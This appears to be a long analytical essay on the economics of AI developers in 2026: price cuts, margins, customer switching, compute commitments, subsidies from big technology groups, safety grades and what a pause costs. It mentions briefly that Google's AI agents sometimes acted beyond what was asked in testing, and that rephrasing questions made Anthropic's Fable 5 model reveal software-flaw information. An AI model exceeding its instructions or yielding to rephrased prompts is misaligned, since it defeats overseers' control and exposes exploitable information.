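OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic lowered the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Large technology companies can push prices down further by subsidizing them with profits from their other businesses.

The table shows what such cuts would do to a company that charges $100 for something that costs $15 to serve, if its serving cost did not change.

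| Price cut | New gross margin | Gross profit left from the original $85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 81% | $65 |
| 50% | 70% | $35 |
| 80% | 25% | $5 |

A 20% price cut barely lowers the gross margin but removes almost a quarter of the gross profit on each sale. If Anthropic had charged 20% less for everything it sold in the first half of 2026, it would have lost $3.3 billion of revenue, nearly five times its operating loss for the period. Lower prices might have attracted more customers, but the company had little spare compute to serve them.

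The published price cuts do not prove that margins were falling, because serving costs can fall too. A newer model may need less compute to give the same answer, and a developer that passes the saving on to customers can cut its price without reducing its margin.

Anthropic's price cut is still hard to explain by a shortage alone. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the same quarter, so it is unlikely to have cut its price to fill idle machines. In the ten-company example, a company in that position would have no reason to charge less. Anthropic may have lowered its price because rivals were drawing its customers away, because Opus had become cheaper to run, or because it wanted to win customers before its new compute arrived.

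Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its present pace. He may be right, but AI companies could still lose money. After a 90% cut, the company in the table would charge $10 for something that costs $15 to serve, and higher usage would add to its losses unless serving became much cheaper.

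### Do customers switch?

A company with loyal customers should lose few of them when a rival releases a better model. Demirer and colleagues tested this by tracking usage for about 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers switched to it within days, mostly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose usage fell by almost as much as the new model's rose. Usage of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed.

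Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, did not visibly take business from any leading model and seems to have attracted new uses instead. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarizes later work, also concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers.

But three weeks may be too short for a large business to change supplier, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies. Over longer periods, the leaders changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models that December had existed in February. Programmers had favoured Anthropic's models until xAI released the cheaper Grok Code Fast 1 in August. An AI company can lose its lead without losing many existing customers if new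 work goes to its rivals.

Researchers disagree about how many buyers use several models. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes businesses as working with several AI companies at once to avoid depending on one. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms used a single model for over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues interpret the limited use of other models as experimentation. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the data are weak evidence of how readily firms would switch developers. A firm that has tried a second model may find it easier to switch later, which gives it bargaining power even while it stays with the first.

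The number of possible alternatives has grown quickly, from 9 developers of language models in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD. Du finds that market concentration fell over three years from the level of a market with about two equal companies to that of a market with about five. But on OpenRouter, individual uses such as programming were still as concentrated as a market with two or three equal companies. This matters for Anthropic because so much of its growth comes from coding. Under the earlier model, such a company would have much more room for restraint than the total number of developers suggests.

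### How sensitive is demand to price?

The best estimates of price elasticity in this market do not apply to companies like Anthropic, which sell closed models. Closed models seldom change price, so Demirer and colleagues studied open ones, which many hosting companies offer at different prices. When a host charged 10% less for a model, usage rose by about 11%, an elasticity of 1.11. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, also estimates an elasticity close to one using OpenRouter data, and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in usage within a model.

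The estimate of 1.11 describes customers choosing between hosts of the same model, not between Claude and Gemini, so putting it into the markup rule doesn't show that AI companies can sustain 90% margins. Even for a host, a 90% margin is hard to believe when 20 others may offer the identical product. Customers probably switch much less in response to day-to-day price changes than they would if a price difference lasted. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for some customers, so part of the response to prices comes from its software.

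Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what Anthropic or OpenAI would lose by raising prices while rivals kept theirs unchanged. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% margin comes from customer loyalty and how much comes from scarce compute.

### Contracts and large customers

Long contracts stop customers from leaving at once, but few of Anthropic's customers have signed them. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026), about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or end the contract with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months' revenue at the third quarter's rate.

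Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. It gives up some of its margin now to make the rest more secure. Buyers may hesitate, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises them to resist long contracts. It adds that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost.

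Large customers can also demand discounts. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, although none accounted for more than 10%. Suppose one threatens to leave unless it gets 20% off. For every $100 the customer now spends, the discount would cost Anthropic $20, while losing the customer would cost it $85 in gross profit. Anthropic should agree if it thinks the chance of losing the customer by refusing is above 24%.

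When compute is scarce, the same threat gives large customers little bargaining power, because Anthropic could sell the freed compute to somebody else. They will have more bargaining power once Anthropic has compute to spare.

Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These cloud companies also sell other developers' models, so a customer can replace Claude without finding a new cloud supplier.

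### When the new compute arrives

Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for compute, and about half of that is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That averages roughly $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of $39 billion a year.

Grandhi reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third. The expensive short-notice compute explains part of the fall. To keep the ratio at $1.72 while spending $106 billion a year on compute, Anthropic would need about $182 billion of annual revenue, nearly three times its third-quarter rate. If its prices halved, it would have to sell more than five times its third-quarter volume.

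Some of the contracts are flexible. Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Once a company must pay for compute whether or not it uses it, serving another customer adds almost nothing to its costs. It would rather sell at a low price than leave the compute idle, much as Roe's steel mill would rather sell at $900 a ton than close. Prices could then fall below the full cost of the compute for a time, and the companies with the largest fixed commitments would be under the most pressure to cut prices.

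Unlike a steel mill, an AI company can also use spare capacity for research. If it values a better next model more than low-priced sales, it can keep some of its new compute off the market, which would slow the fall in prices. It would still need enough income from its other sales to pay for that compute.

Investors have paid prices that depend on margins lasting well beyond the shortage. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue Anthropic would need to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion if investors want a 15% annual return. In ten years, it would need $1.47 trillion a year if it kept 25% of revenue as cash, or $879 billion if it kept 40%. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash earned after the tenth year. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, are more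 optimistic and think Anthropic can use its pricing power and high margins to extend its lead. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to investors.

The end of the compute shortage would make safety testing cheaper for a company and turning away risky customers more expensive. While compute is scarce, a company that refuses a customer can easily sell the same compute to someone else, but it loses sales when it uses compute for safety tests. Once it has compute to spare, testing displaces few sales, and refusing a customer leaves machines idle.

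Scarce compute also limits how much business a rival can take. If the company with the doubtful model waits three months while its rival's data centres are full, many of its customers will have to stay with its older model. A rival with idle machines can serve those customers at once and has good reason to offer them a discount.

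## Do search, advertising and cloud profits give big technology companies more room for restraint?

Anthropic has to pay for restraint from its own sales or its investors' money. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can also draw on profits from search, advertising, software and cloud computing. These profits could pay for far more caution than a stand-alone company can afford, but they can also fund lower prices or faster development. By late 2026, three of the four companies were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

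### Large profits and little spare cash

The table covers July to September 2026. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment.

| $ billion | Operating profit | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 45.9 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Alphabet | 40.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 28.1 | about 55 | −42.4 (twelve months) |
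| Meta | 13.0 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The table shows a quarter of the 2026 amount. The profit Meta (2026) reported would have been $22.9 billion without the cost of a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health.

A company can be very profitable and still run short of cash, because it must pay for a data centre upfront, but the expense reduces its profit gradually over the years the centre is in use. Alphabet's quarterly operating profit rose by 30% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that the company's capital spending reached a record in the same quarter.

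Alphabet's profits give it plenty of room for restraint, but it has no surplus cash. A safety programme equal to 20% of Anthropic's third-quarter compute would have cost $2.0 billion, or about 5% of the profit Alphabet had left after paying for its own AI research. Yet Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). It had already raised $49.6 billion by selling shares in June.

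This shortage is largely a choice, since Alphabet's free cash flow would have been slightly positive if it had cut its capital spending by a fifth. But its contracts limit how fast it could do that. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports purchase commitments of $924.4 billion, nearly six years of operating profit at the third quarter's rate. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' spending on data centres and power equipment.

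Amazon's quarterly interest bill rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion in a year, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera* (2026). Microsoft is in a stronger position. It repaid $4.85 billion of debt during the quarter, as ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* reports, and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders.

Investors currently seem more worried about these companies spending too much than moving too slowly. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Alphabet's shares fell 8% after its results, while Microsoft's rose after it spent less than it had forecast. Alphabet's profit also missed expectations, so spending may explain only part of the fall. Still, shareholders might welcome a slower building programme. They would have less reason to welcome a company holding back a finished model, since it has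 already paid for the computers that would run the model.

### Where the AI costs are

None of the four companies publishes a profit figure for its AI models. Alphabet comes closest. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026) shows these results:

| Part of Alphabet | Operating result, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Google Services (search, YouTube, Android) | +39.5 |
| Google Cloud | +8.8 |
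| Other businesses, such as driverless taxis | −1.8 |
| "Alphabet-level activities" | −5.8 |
| **Total** | **+40.8** |

The last loss includes the cost of developing general AI models, but also philanthropy, head-office costs and some fines. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini without paying for this shared research. If the whole $5.8 billion had gone on models and Google Cloud had paid it, the division would have earned $3.0 billion instead of $8.8 billion. That calculation charges Google Cloud too much, because Gemini also serves search, but it shows why the division's profit isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

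The other companies disclose even less. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta's apps earned $17.1 billion in the third quarter and its virtual-reality business lost $4.1 billion, with no separate figure for AI. Microsoft now reports its cloud services, business software and AI together, in a segment that brings in 83% of its revenue. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* does separate the effect of its investment in OpenAI, which added $207 million to net income after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon's cloud division, which both pays for AI and sells it, earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion total.

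When a company's accounts combine AI with its other businesses, it can more easily hide neglect of safety, because outsiders cannot see whether it has cut its safety budget. Such accounts may also make it easier for a company to be cautious. Anthropic's investors will see the effect of a delayed model in the next quarter's revenue, but Alphabet's may not be able to find the loss among $128 billion of sales.

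### How head office divides the money

Economists call the movement of money between a company's divisions an internal capital market. In Jeremy Stein's 1997 theory, outside investors know too little about individual projects to fund every good one, but a head office knows more. It can therefore give a promising division more money than that division earns or could borrow, and it can spend a profitable division's earnings elsewhere.

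A division's budget depends on how its expected returns compare with those elsewhere in the company. Suppose head office has $10 billion for one project. A new data centre would return 12%. The AI laboratory would return 15% if it released its next model on time, but only 9% if it waited for more testing. A head office that cared only about returns would fund the laboratory only if it released the model on time. A rich parent company can therefore put its AI researchers under pressure much like that from investors.

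Owen Lamont showed in 1997 that such support can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the division receiving it. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses more than was typical in those industries. The cuts fell mainly on businesses that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before. By the same logic, a fall in advertising revenue could reduce the money for AI safety at Google or Meta even if their AI products were selling well.

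Head offices do move large sums between businesses. Meta expects its virtual-reality losses to shrink from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, as it shifts investment mainly towards AI. It is also creating a class of non-voting shares, which will let it raise money while Mark Zuckerberg keeps control. A founder with that much control could choose or refuse restraint against other shareholders' wishes.

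### Deep pockets

A rich parent can also use its money against rivals. Lester Telser described the basic argument in 1966, that a company with large reserves can sell below cost until a poorer competitor runs out of money, then raise its prices.

Suppose a stand-alone AI company has $12 billion in reserve. A technology group with three times its sales cuts prices until both lose money on every sale. The stand-alone company loses $1 billion a quarter and the group loses $3 billion. After three years the stand-alone company has used up its reserve, but the group has lost $36 billion, which it will recover only if no other developer or open model keeps prices down afterwards. Telser noted that the two companies would do better to merge than to fight, though competition law might forbid the merger.

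The argument doesn't explain why investors wouldn't lend the smaller company enough to hold out. In 1990, Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein argued that investors cannot easily tell whether managers are using their money well, so they threaten to stop funding a company after poor results. The threat disciplines managers, but it also gives a rich rival a reason to make the company's results worse. If investors promised to keep funding the company whatever its results, the rival would lose that reason, but the investors would no longer have the threat to discipline managers.

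The same threat could discourage a pause. A company that holds back a model will report weak sales, and its investors may not be able to tell caution from failure. Anthropic is less exposed than most because it has already raised so much money, whereas a developer that has to return to its investors every year would be more exposed, whether or not a rival cuts its prices.

Proving that a company is trying to ruin its rivals is hard, because low prices are also an ordinary way to win customers. In late 2025, Google gave customers of the Indian telephone company Jio eighteen months of its paid AI service for free. At about the same time, OpenAI, which had no search profits, offered Indians a free year of a cheaper ChatGPT plan. Stand-alone companies can evidently subsidize customers too, as long as investors will pay for it.

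The $2.0 billion that would pay for the safety programme in the earlier comparison could instead fund a 12% price cut on everything Anthropic sold in the third quarter. It could also buy more compute to train the next model, which would speed up the race.

### SpaceX is a weaker backer

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Before that, Bloomberg had reported that xAI used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, or $10.4 billion a year. Reuters put SpaceX's profit for 2025 at about $8 billion before interest, tax and the wearing out of equipment. At those rates, rockets and satellites could not have covered xAI's spending even if SpaceX had built no new ones.

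SpaceX has since relied heavily on outside money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company raised $86 billion by listing its shares in June 2026 and later signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion. SpaceX also rents compute to Anthropic, which competes with xAI. It therefore gives xAI access to capital and a second source of income, but not the kind of steady surplus that search gives Google.

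### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's history is the best-known test of whether a rich parent makes an AI developer cautious. In May 2021 the company announced LaMDA, a conversational model. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the model's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted to let outsiders use their chatbot, but that executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting some members of the public try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

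OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and that a presentation described plans to review products faster and "recalibrate" the risks the company would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. She said that the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

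Search profits may have allowed Google to delay a chatbot, but they cannot explain why the delay ended. Alphabet made an operating profit of $78.7 billion in 2021, so it could easily forgo whatever a chatbot might have earned. Its profits were still large when its caution faded, at $74.8 billion in 2022 and $84.3 billion in 2023.

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work on invention suggests a less flattering explanation. A monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's existing one. Economists call this the replacement effect, though elsewhere in this discussion "replacement" means a rival taking over the business. Suppose search earns Google $80 billion a year, and a chatbot would earn $20 billion but take $15 billion from search. A newcomer would gain $20 billion by releasing the chatbot, while Google would gain only $5 billion.

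Once the newcomer has released its chatbot, Google's search business loses the $15 billion whether or not Google releases its own. If Google can still earn $10 billion by releasing one, its incentive to do so has doubled. Arrow's argument can therefore explain both why Google delayed and why it then hurried. Google also had reason to worry about costs. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

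A simpler possibility is that LaMDA wasn't good enough. Google's researchers reported in 2022 that it remained below human level on safety and on supporting its claims with known sources. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT also made things up, but people expected more of Google. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation.

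Of the three explanations, the replacement effect best fits the timing, because Google is unlikely to have solved LaMDA's problems in the few months after ChatGPT appeared. But Google also learned from ChatGPT's release that many people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, so a company worried only about quality might have changed its mind too. Concern for reputation overlaps with the first explanation, because a company that expects valuable future profits has a reason to protect its reputation, as did the banks Michael Keeley studied.

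Google kept its search profits, and its search revenue was still growing by 12% a year in the third quarter of 2026, perhaps because it hurried. But the threat of losing those profits was enough to change its behaviour. A company's wealth is therefore a poor guide to its caution when a rival threatens the source of that wealth.

### Do subsidized companies have better safety records?

Google and Meta did worse than OpenAI and Anthropic in independent gradings in 2025, the opposite of what we would expect if having a rich parent company made AI developers more careful. The table gives two grades from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, and one from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

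| Company | Funding in 2025 | Institute, July | Institute, December | SaferAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sales and investors | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Sales and investors | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Search and cloud profits | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | Advertising profits | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | Mostly investors | D | D | 18% |

Grades vary more among stand-alone companies than between them and the subsidized ones. Zhipu, which relied on investors, and DeepSeek, which was funded by its founder's hedge fund, both received an F in July. Alibaba, which has a large retail business, received a D− in December. Anthropic's high grade probably has more to do with its founders, several of whom left OpenAI partly over safety, than with how it raised money.

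Published safety reports show a similar pattern. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety testing three weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a promise made at the Seoul AI summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. xAI took about six weeks to publish a report for Grok 4. Anthropic published a detailed report on Claude Opus 4 on the day of release.

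All the companies in the table, along with Microsoft and Amazon, had published safety frameworks by the end of August 2025, so having one does not set the subsidized companies apart. The grades rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer with careful private tests and poor public reports would score badly.

The record for 2026 is also mixed. Rijo reports that Alphabet warned in its October filing that Google's AI agents have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do, and Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. These disclosures are too different to rank the companies by. Together with the 2025 grades, they do not support the idea that profits from another business reliably make an AI developer more careful.

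### Owners, suppliers, resellers and rivals

Rich groups and stand-alone companies are less separate than they appear in the table, because the groups fund and supply the companies they compete with. The figures for Amazon and Google, and all three compute commitments, come from Hindustan Times.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invested in Anthropic | about $18bn | about $23bn | up to $5bn promised in 2025 |
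| Further investment, with conditions | up to $15bn | $20bn | None reported |
| Minimum Anthropic must spend on its compute | $110bn | $114.5bn | $44.9bn |
| Sells Claude to its cloud customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes competing models | Nova | Gemini | MAI |

Microsoft also owns a large share of OpenAI. Amazon (2026) says it sells OpenAI's models alongside Claude, Grok and models from two Chinese developers. According to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, and CNBC attributed the loss to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Google therefore has a financial interest in the success of at least two of Gemini's competitors.

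These ties could soften competition. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Google's cloud, and Google keeps a $30 fee. Anthropic pays Google $15 for compute, on which Google makes $5. That leaves Anthropic with $55. Google owns a tenth of the company, so its share is $5.50 and its total benefit is $40.50. If the customer spent the $100 on Gemini instead, and serving them cost $15, Google would make $85. Winning the customer for Gemini is therefore worth an extra $44.50 to Google, about half of the $85 it would be worth without the ties.

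If the customer bought Claude through Amazon and Anthropic ran it on Amazon's machines, Google's only benefit would be its $5.50 share of Anthropic's profit. Switching that customer to Gemini would bring Google $79.50. Google's incentive to take Anthropic's customers is therefore weakened mainly by fees and compute sales, and only a little by ownership alone. Even in the first case, Google still gains by taking the business, so a cautious Anthropic cannot count on its investors not to compete for its customers.

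The ties also give the cloud companies power over Anthropic. Their marketplaces supplied 11% of its revenue in 2023 and now supply nearly half. Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms and could favour their own models. Google's further $20 billion depends on performance targets. If the targets reward fast growth, delaying a model could cost Anthropic investment as well as sales.

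Anthropic also has some power over its suppliers, because it buys from three that compete with each other, and they would lose a huge customer if it failed. Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments in one quarter of 2025. A price war that destroyed Anthropic would wipe out much of the value of Google's and Amazon's stakes in it, so the deep-pocket argument is weaker for them than for a rival with no stake.

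A June 2026 episode shows how hard it can be to separate a supplier's safety concerns from its commercial interests. Amazon's researchers reportedly tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and found that rephrasing a question made the model reveal information about software flaws. According to media accounts collected in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon took the finding to the White House. The government then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic took it offline.

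Some reports said Amazon had warned Anthropic first, and Amazon's researchers may have been sincerely worried. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could find them too. One analyst quoted by Roytburg thought Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy, and another thought Amazon had little to lose if the leading developer had a setback. A competitor with early access has the skill to find a real danger, but it also has a reason to exaggerate it.

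Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use their position as cloud providers more even-handedly by refusing to sell any model that had not passed certain tests. Like the investment funds in Roe's account, they would be holding every developer to one standard. A developer that skipped the tests would lose access to many business customers. Competition authorities might object to three rivals agreeing on such a rule, and developers could still sell directly or give their models away. The rule would also have to cover the cloud companies' own models, including Gemini, or it would become another way to favour them over Claude.

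## What does an AI company lose when it pauses?

A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training, releasing or selling a model. A company can stop training but keep selling, or hold back one model while it trains another, so what it loses depends on which activity it pauses.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What continues | What the company loses first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a training run | Work on the next model | Sales of existing models | Time |
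| Delaying a release | Sales of a finished model | Sales of older models, research with the new one | Sales it expected to make |
| Restricting a release | Sales to most customers | Sales to chosen users | Sales to everyone else |
| Withdrawing a product | Sales of a model already in use | Sales of other models | Sales it was already making |

Stopping a training run does not reduce sales at first, because customers keep buying the existing models. The company loses sales months later, when its next model arrives late. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

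A company that delays a release has already paid for the training. In an earlier example, a model cost $9 billion to train and brought in $1 billion a month for twelve months, after serving and sales costs. When a model goes out of date depends largely on rivals, so a three-month delay may shorten its selling life to nine months. The company would then collect $9 billion, which covers the training and leaves nothing for overheads or investors.

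A company that restricts a release keeps some of that income. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations, for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company can also exclude particular customers. In August, Anthropic cut off the customers who had broken its rules, who had supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue, Grandhi reports. Revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, although the cut-off was in effect for only part of the quarter.

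Withdrawing a product does the most immediate damage because, unlike delaying one, it takes away something customers already use. A business that has built software on a withdrawn model must change that software at short notice. Some of these customers will move to the company's other models, and others may decide they need a second supplier.

### Sales and the age of a model

Anthropic earned more than 80% of its $17 billion in third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old.

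A six-month pause might put only part of this at risk. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and its customers always move to the newest one. Nearly all its revenue will come from models less than six months old, even if every customer would have been content with the old model for another year. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the new model's users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at least some of the 80% reflects customers moving between Anthropic's own models.

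How much a company loses by pausing depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a rough third quarter because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), but by only 47% in the third. A company that falls behind its rivals may therefore see its growth slow before customers leave. The comparison with a pause is loose, though, because Anthropic was still releasing new models that quarter and a shortage of compute also held back its sales.

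Most departing business customers would probably go to OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on language models through APIs and OpenAI 31%, Observer reports. To take over a quarter of Anthropic's sales of recent models, worth $3.4 billion, OpenAI would have to immediately increase its quarterly revenue of roughly $10 billion by about a third, on top of its own growth. If it lacked the compute, some customers would have to wait or use a weaker model.

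### How long a lead lasts

A leading company can lose its place quickly. In Epoch AI's record of top test scores, the median time in first place is about seven weeks. If the risk of losing first place is the same every week, a leader that releases nothing has about a 65% chance of still being first after one month and about a 28% chance after three.

PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that leads on tests last much longer, with a half-life of six to twelve months. If this means that half of all leads last at least that long, a leader that paused for three months would have a 71% to 84% chance of keeping its lead. The two estimates may describe different things. A model needs to be only slightly better to take the top score, while PitchBook may have meant leads large enough for customers to notice.

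PitchBook also argues that switching remains difficult for customers even after a company loses its lead on tests. Many companies have connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to their systems for checking and releasing software and to their compliance procedures, so replacing it takes more work than choosing a different model from a list. A paused company could therefore lose first place on tests well before it lost these customers, though they might give their new projects to a rival.

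The company with the doubtful model has a rival only weeks behind. If it delays the release by three months, its model may never be the best one on sale, and the company loses the weeks in which it could have charged the most.

### Bills that a pause does not stop

An AI company signs contracts for compute years before it knows how much it will need. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year ending September 2027. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

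The bills grow after the first year. About $447.5 billion of the earlier total is due by the end of 2030, according to The Tribune. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves around $116 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Payments on much of the rest continue until 2045. The total excludes agreements without fixed amounts, under which Anthropic may have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

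Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but the largest ones bind it for years.

| Supplier | Size of the commitment | Can Anthropic leave early? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | At least $110bn, until 2036 | No, it pays whatever it uses |
| Google | About $121.3bn | It must pay for most or all of it, whatever it uses |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | It must pay for at least $31bn, whatever it uses |
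| SpaceX | Up to $3bn a month, through 2029 | Yes, from 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86bn, through 2033 and 2034 | Terms not reported |

The Google figure comes from Rijo. The monthly SpaceX figure comes from Grandhi and applies once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Muppidi and Hirsch give the terms for leaving the SpaceX contract. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the payments that Anthropic owes regardless of use. The Journal based that description on an earlier draft of the prospectus, when the Google and Microsoft commitments were smaller.

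Even the right to cancel helps little in a short pause. If Anthropic gave SpaceX notice on the first day of a three-month halt, it would still owe up to $9 billion before the contract ended, and the halt would be over by then. Anthropic would also have given up compute it needed to resume.

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has signed at least $417 billion of contracts since late 2025 that it must honour whatever happens to its business. Including contracts that it can cancel or has only planned nearly doubles the total. Some of the larger sum also depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, so Anthropic would pay less if data centres were late. The easiest cost to cut is compute bought at short notice, because a company that halts a large training run could buy less of it.

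Anthropic signed these contracts expecting fast growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover their cost. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, as quoted by Herrera and Kahn. A pause therefore costs such a company more than it would cost a company with the same current sales but fewer of these contracts.

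### Does lost research time compound?

If AI models help to build their successors, a company that pauses for three months may end up behind by more than three months of ordinary work. Suppose a rival's research speeds up by 10% every quarter because its tools improve. The rival makes 1 unit of progress in the first quarter, 1.1 in the second and 1.21 in the third. The paused company makes no progress in the first quarter, then follows the same path one quarter later. It is 1 unit behind when the pause ends and 2.1 units behind two years later.

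The paused company is still only three months late at every stage, but the difference between the two companies' models on any given day grows. If customers switch to the better model because of that difference, the paused company has less money for research and starts to fall more than three months behind.

Anthropic's own figures give some support to the idea that AI speeds up research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Rijo quotes a warning in the November filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI in a continuous loop, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

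The share of code that a model writes is a poor measure of how much sooner the next model arrives. If programming took three of the twelve months needed to produce a model, and AI did that work instantly, the model would still take nine months. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. The filing's warning is also a forecast, based partly on models that Anthropic had not yet built.

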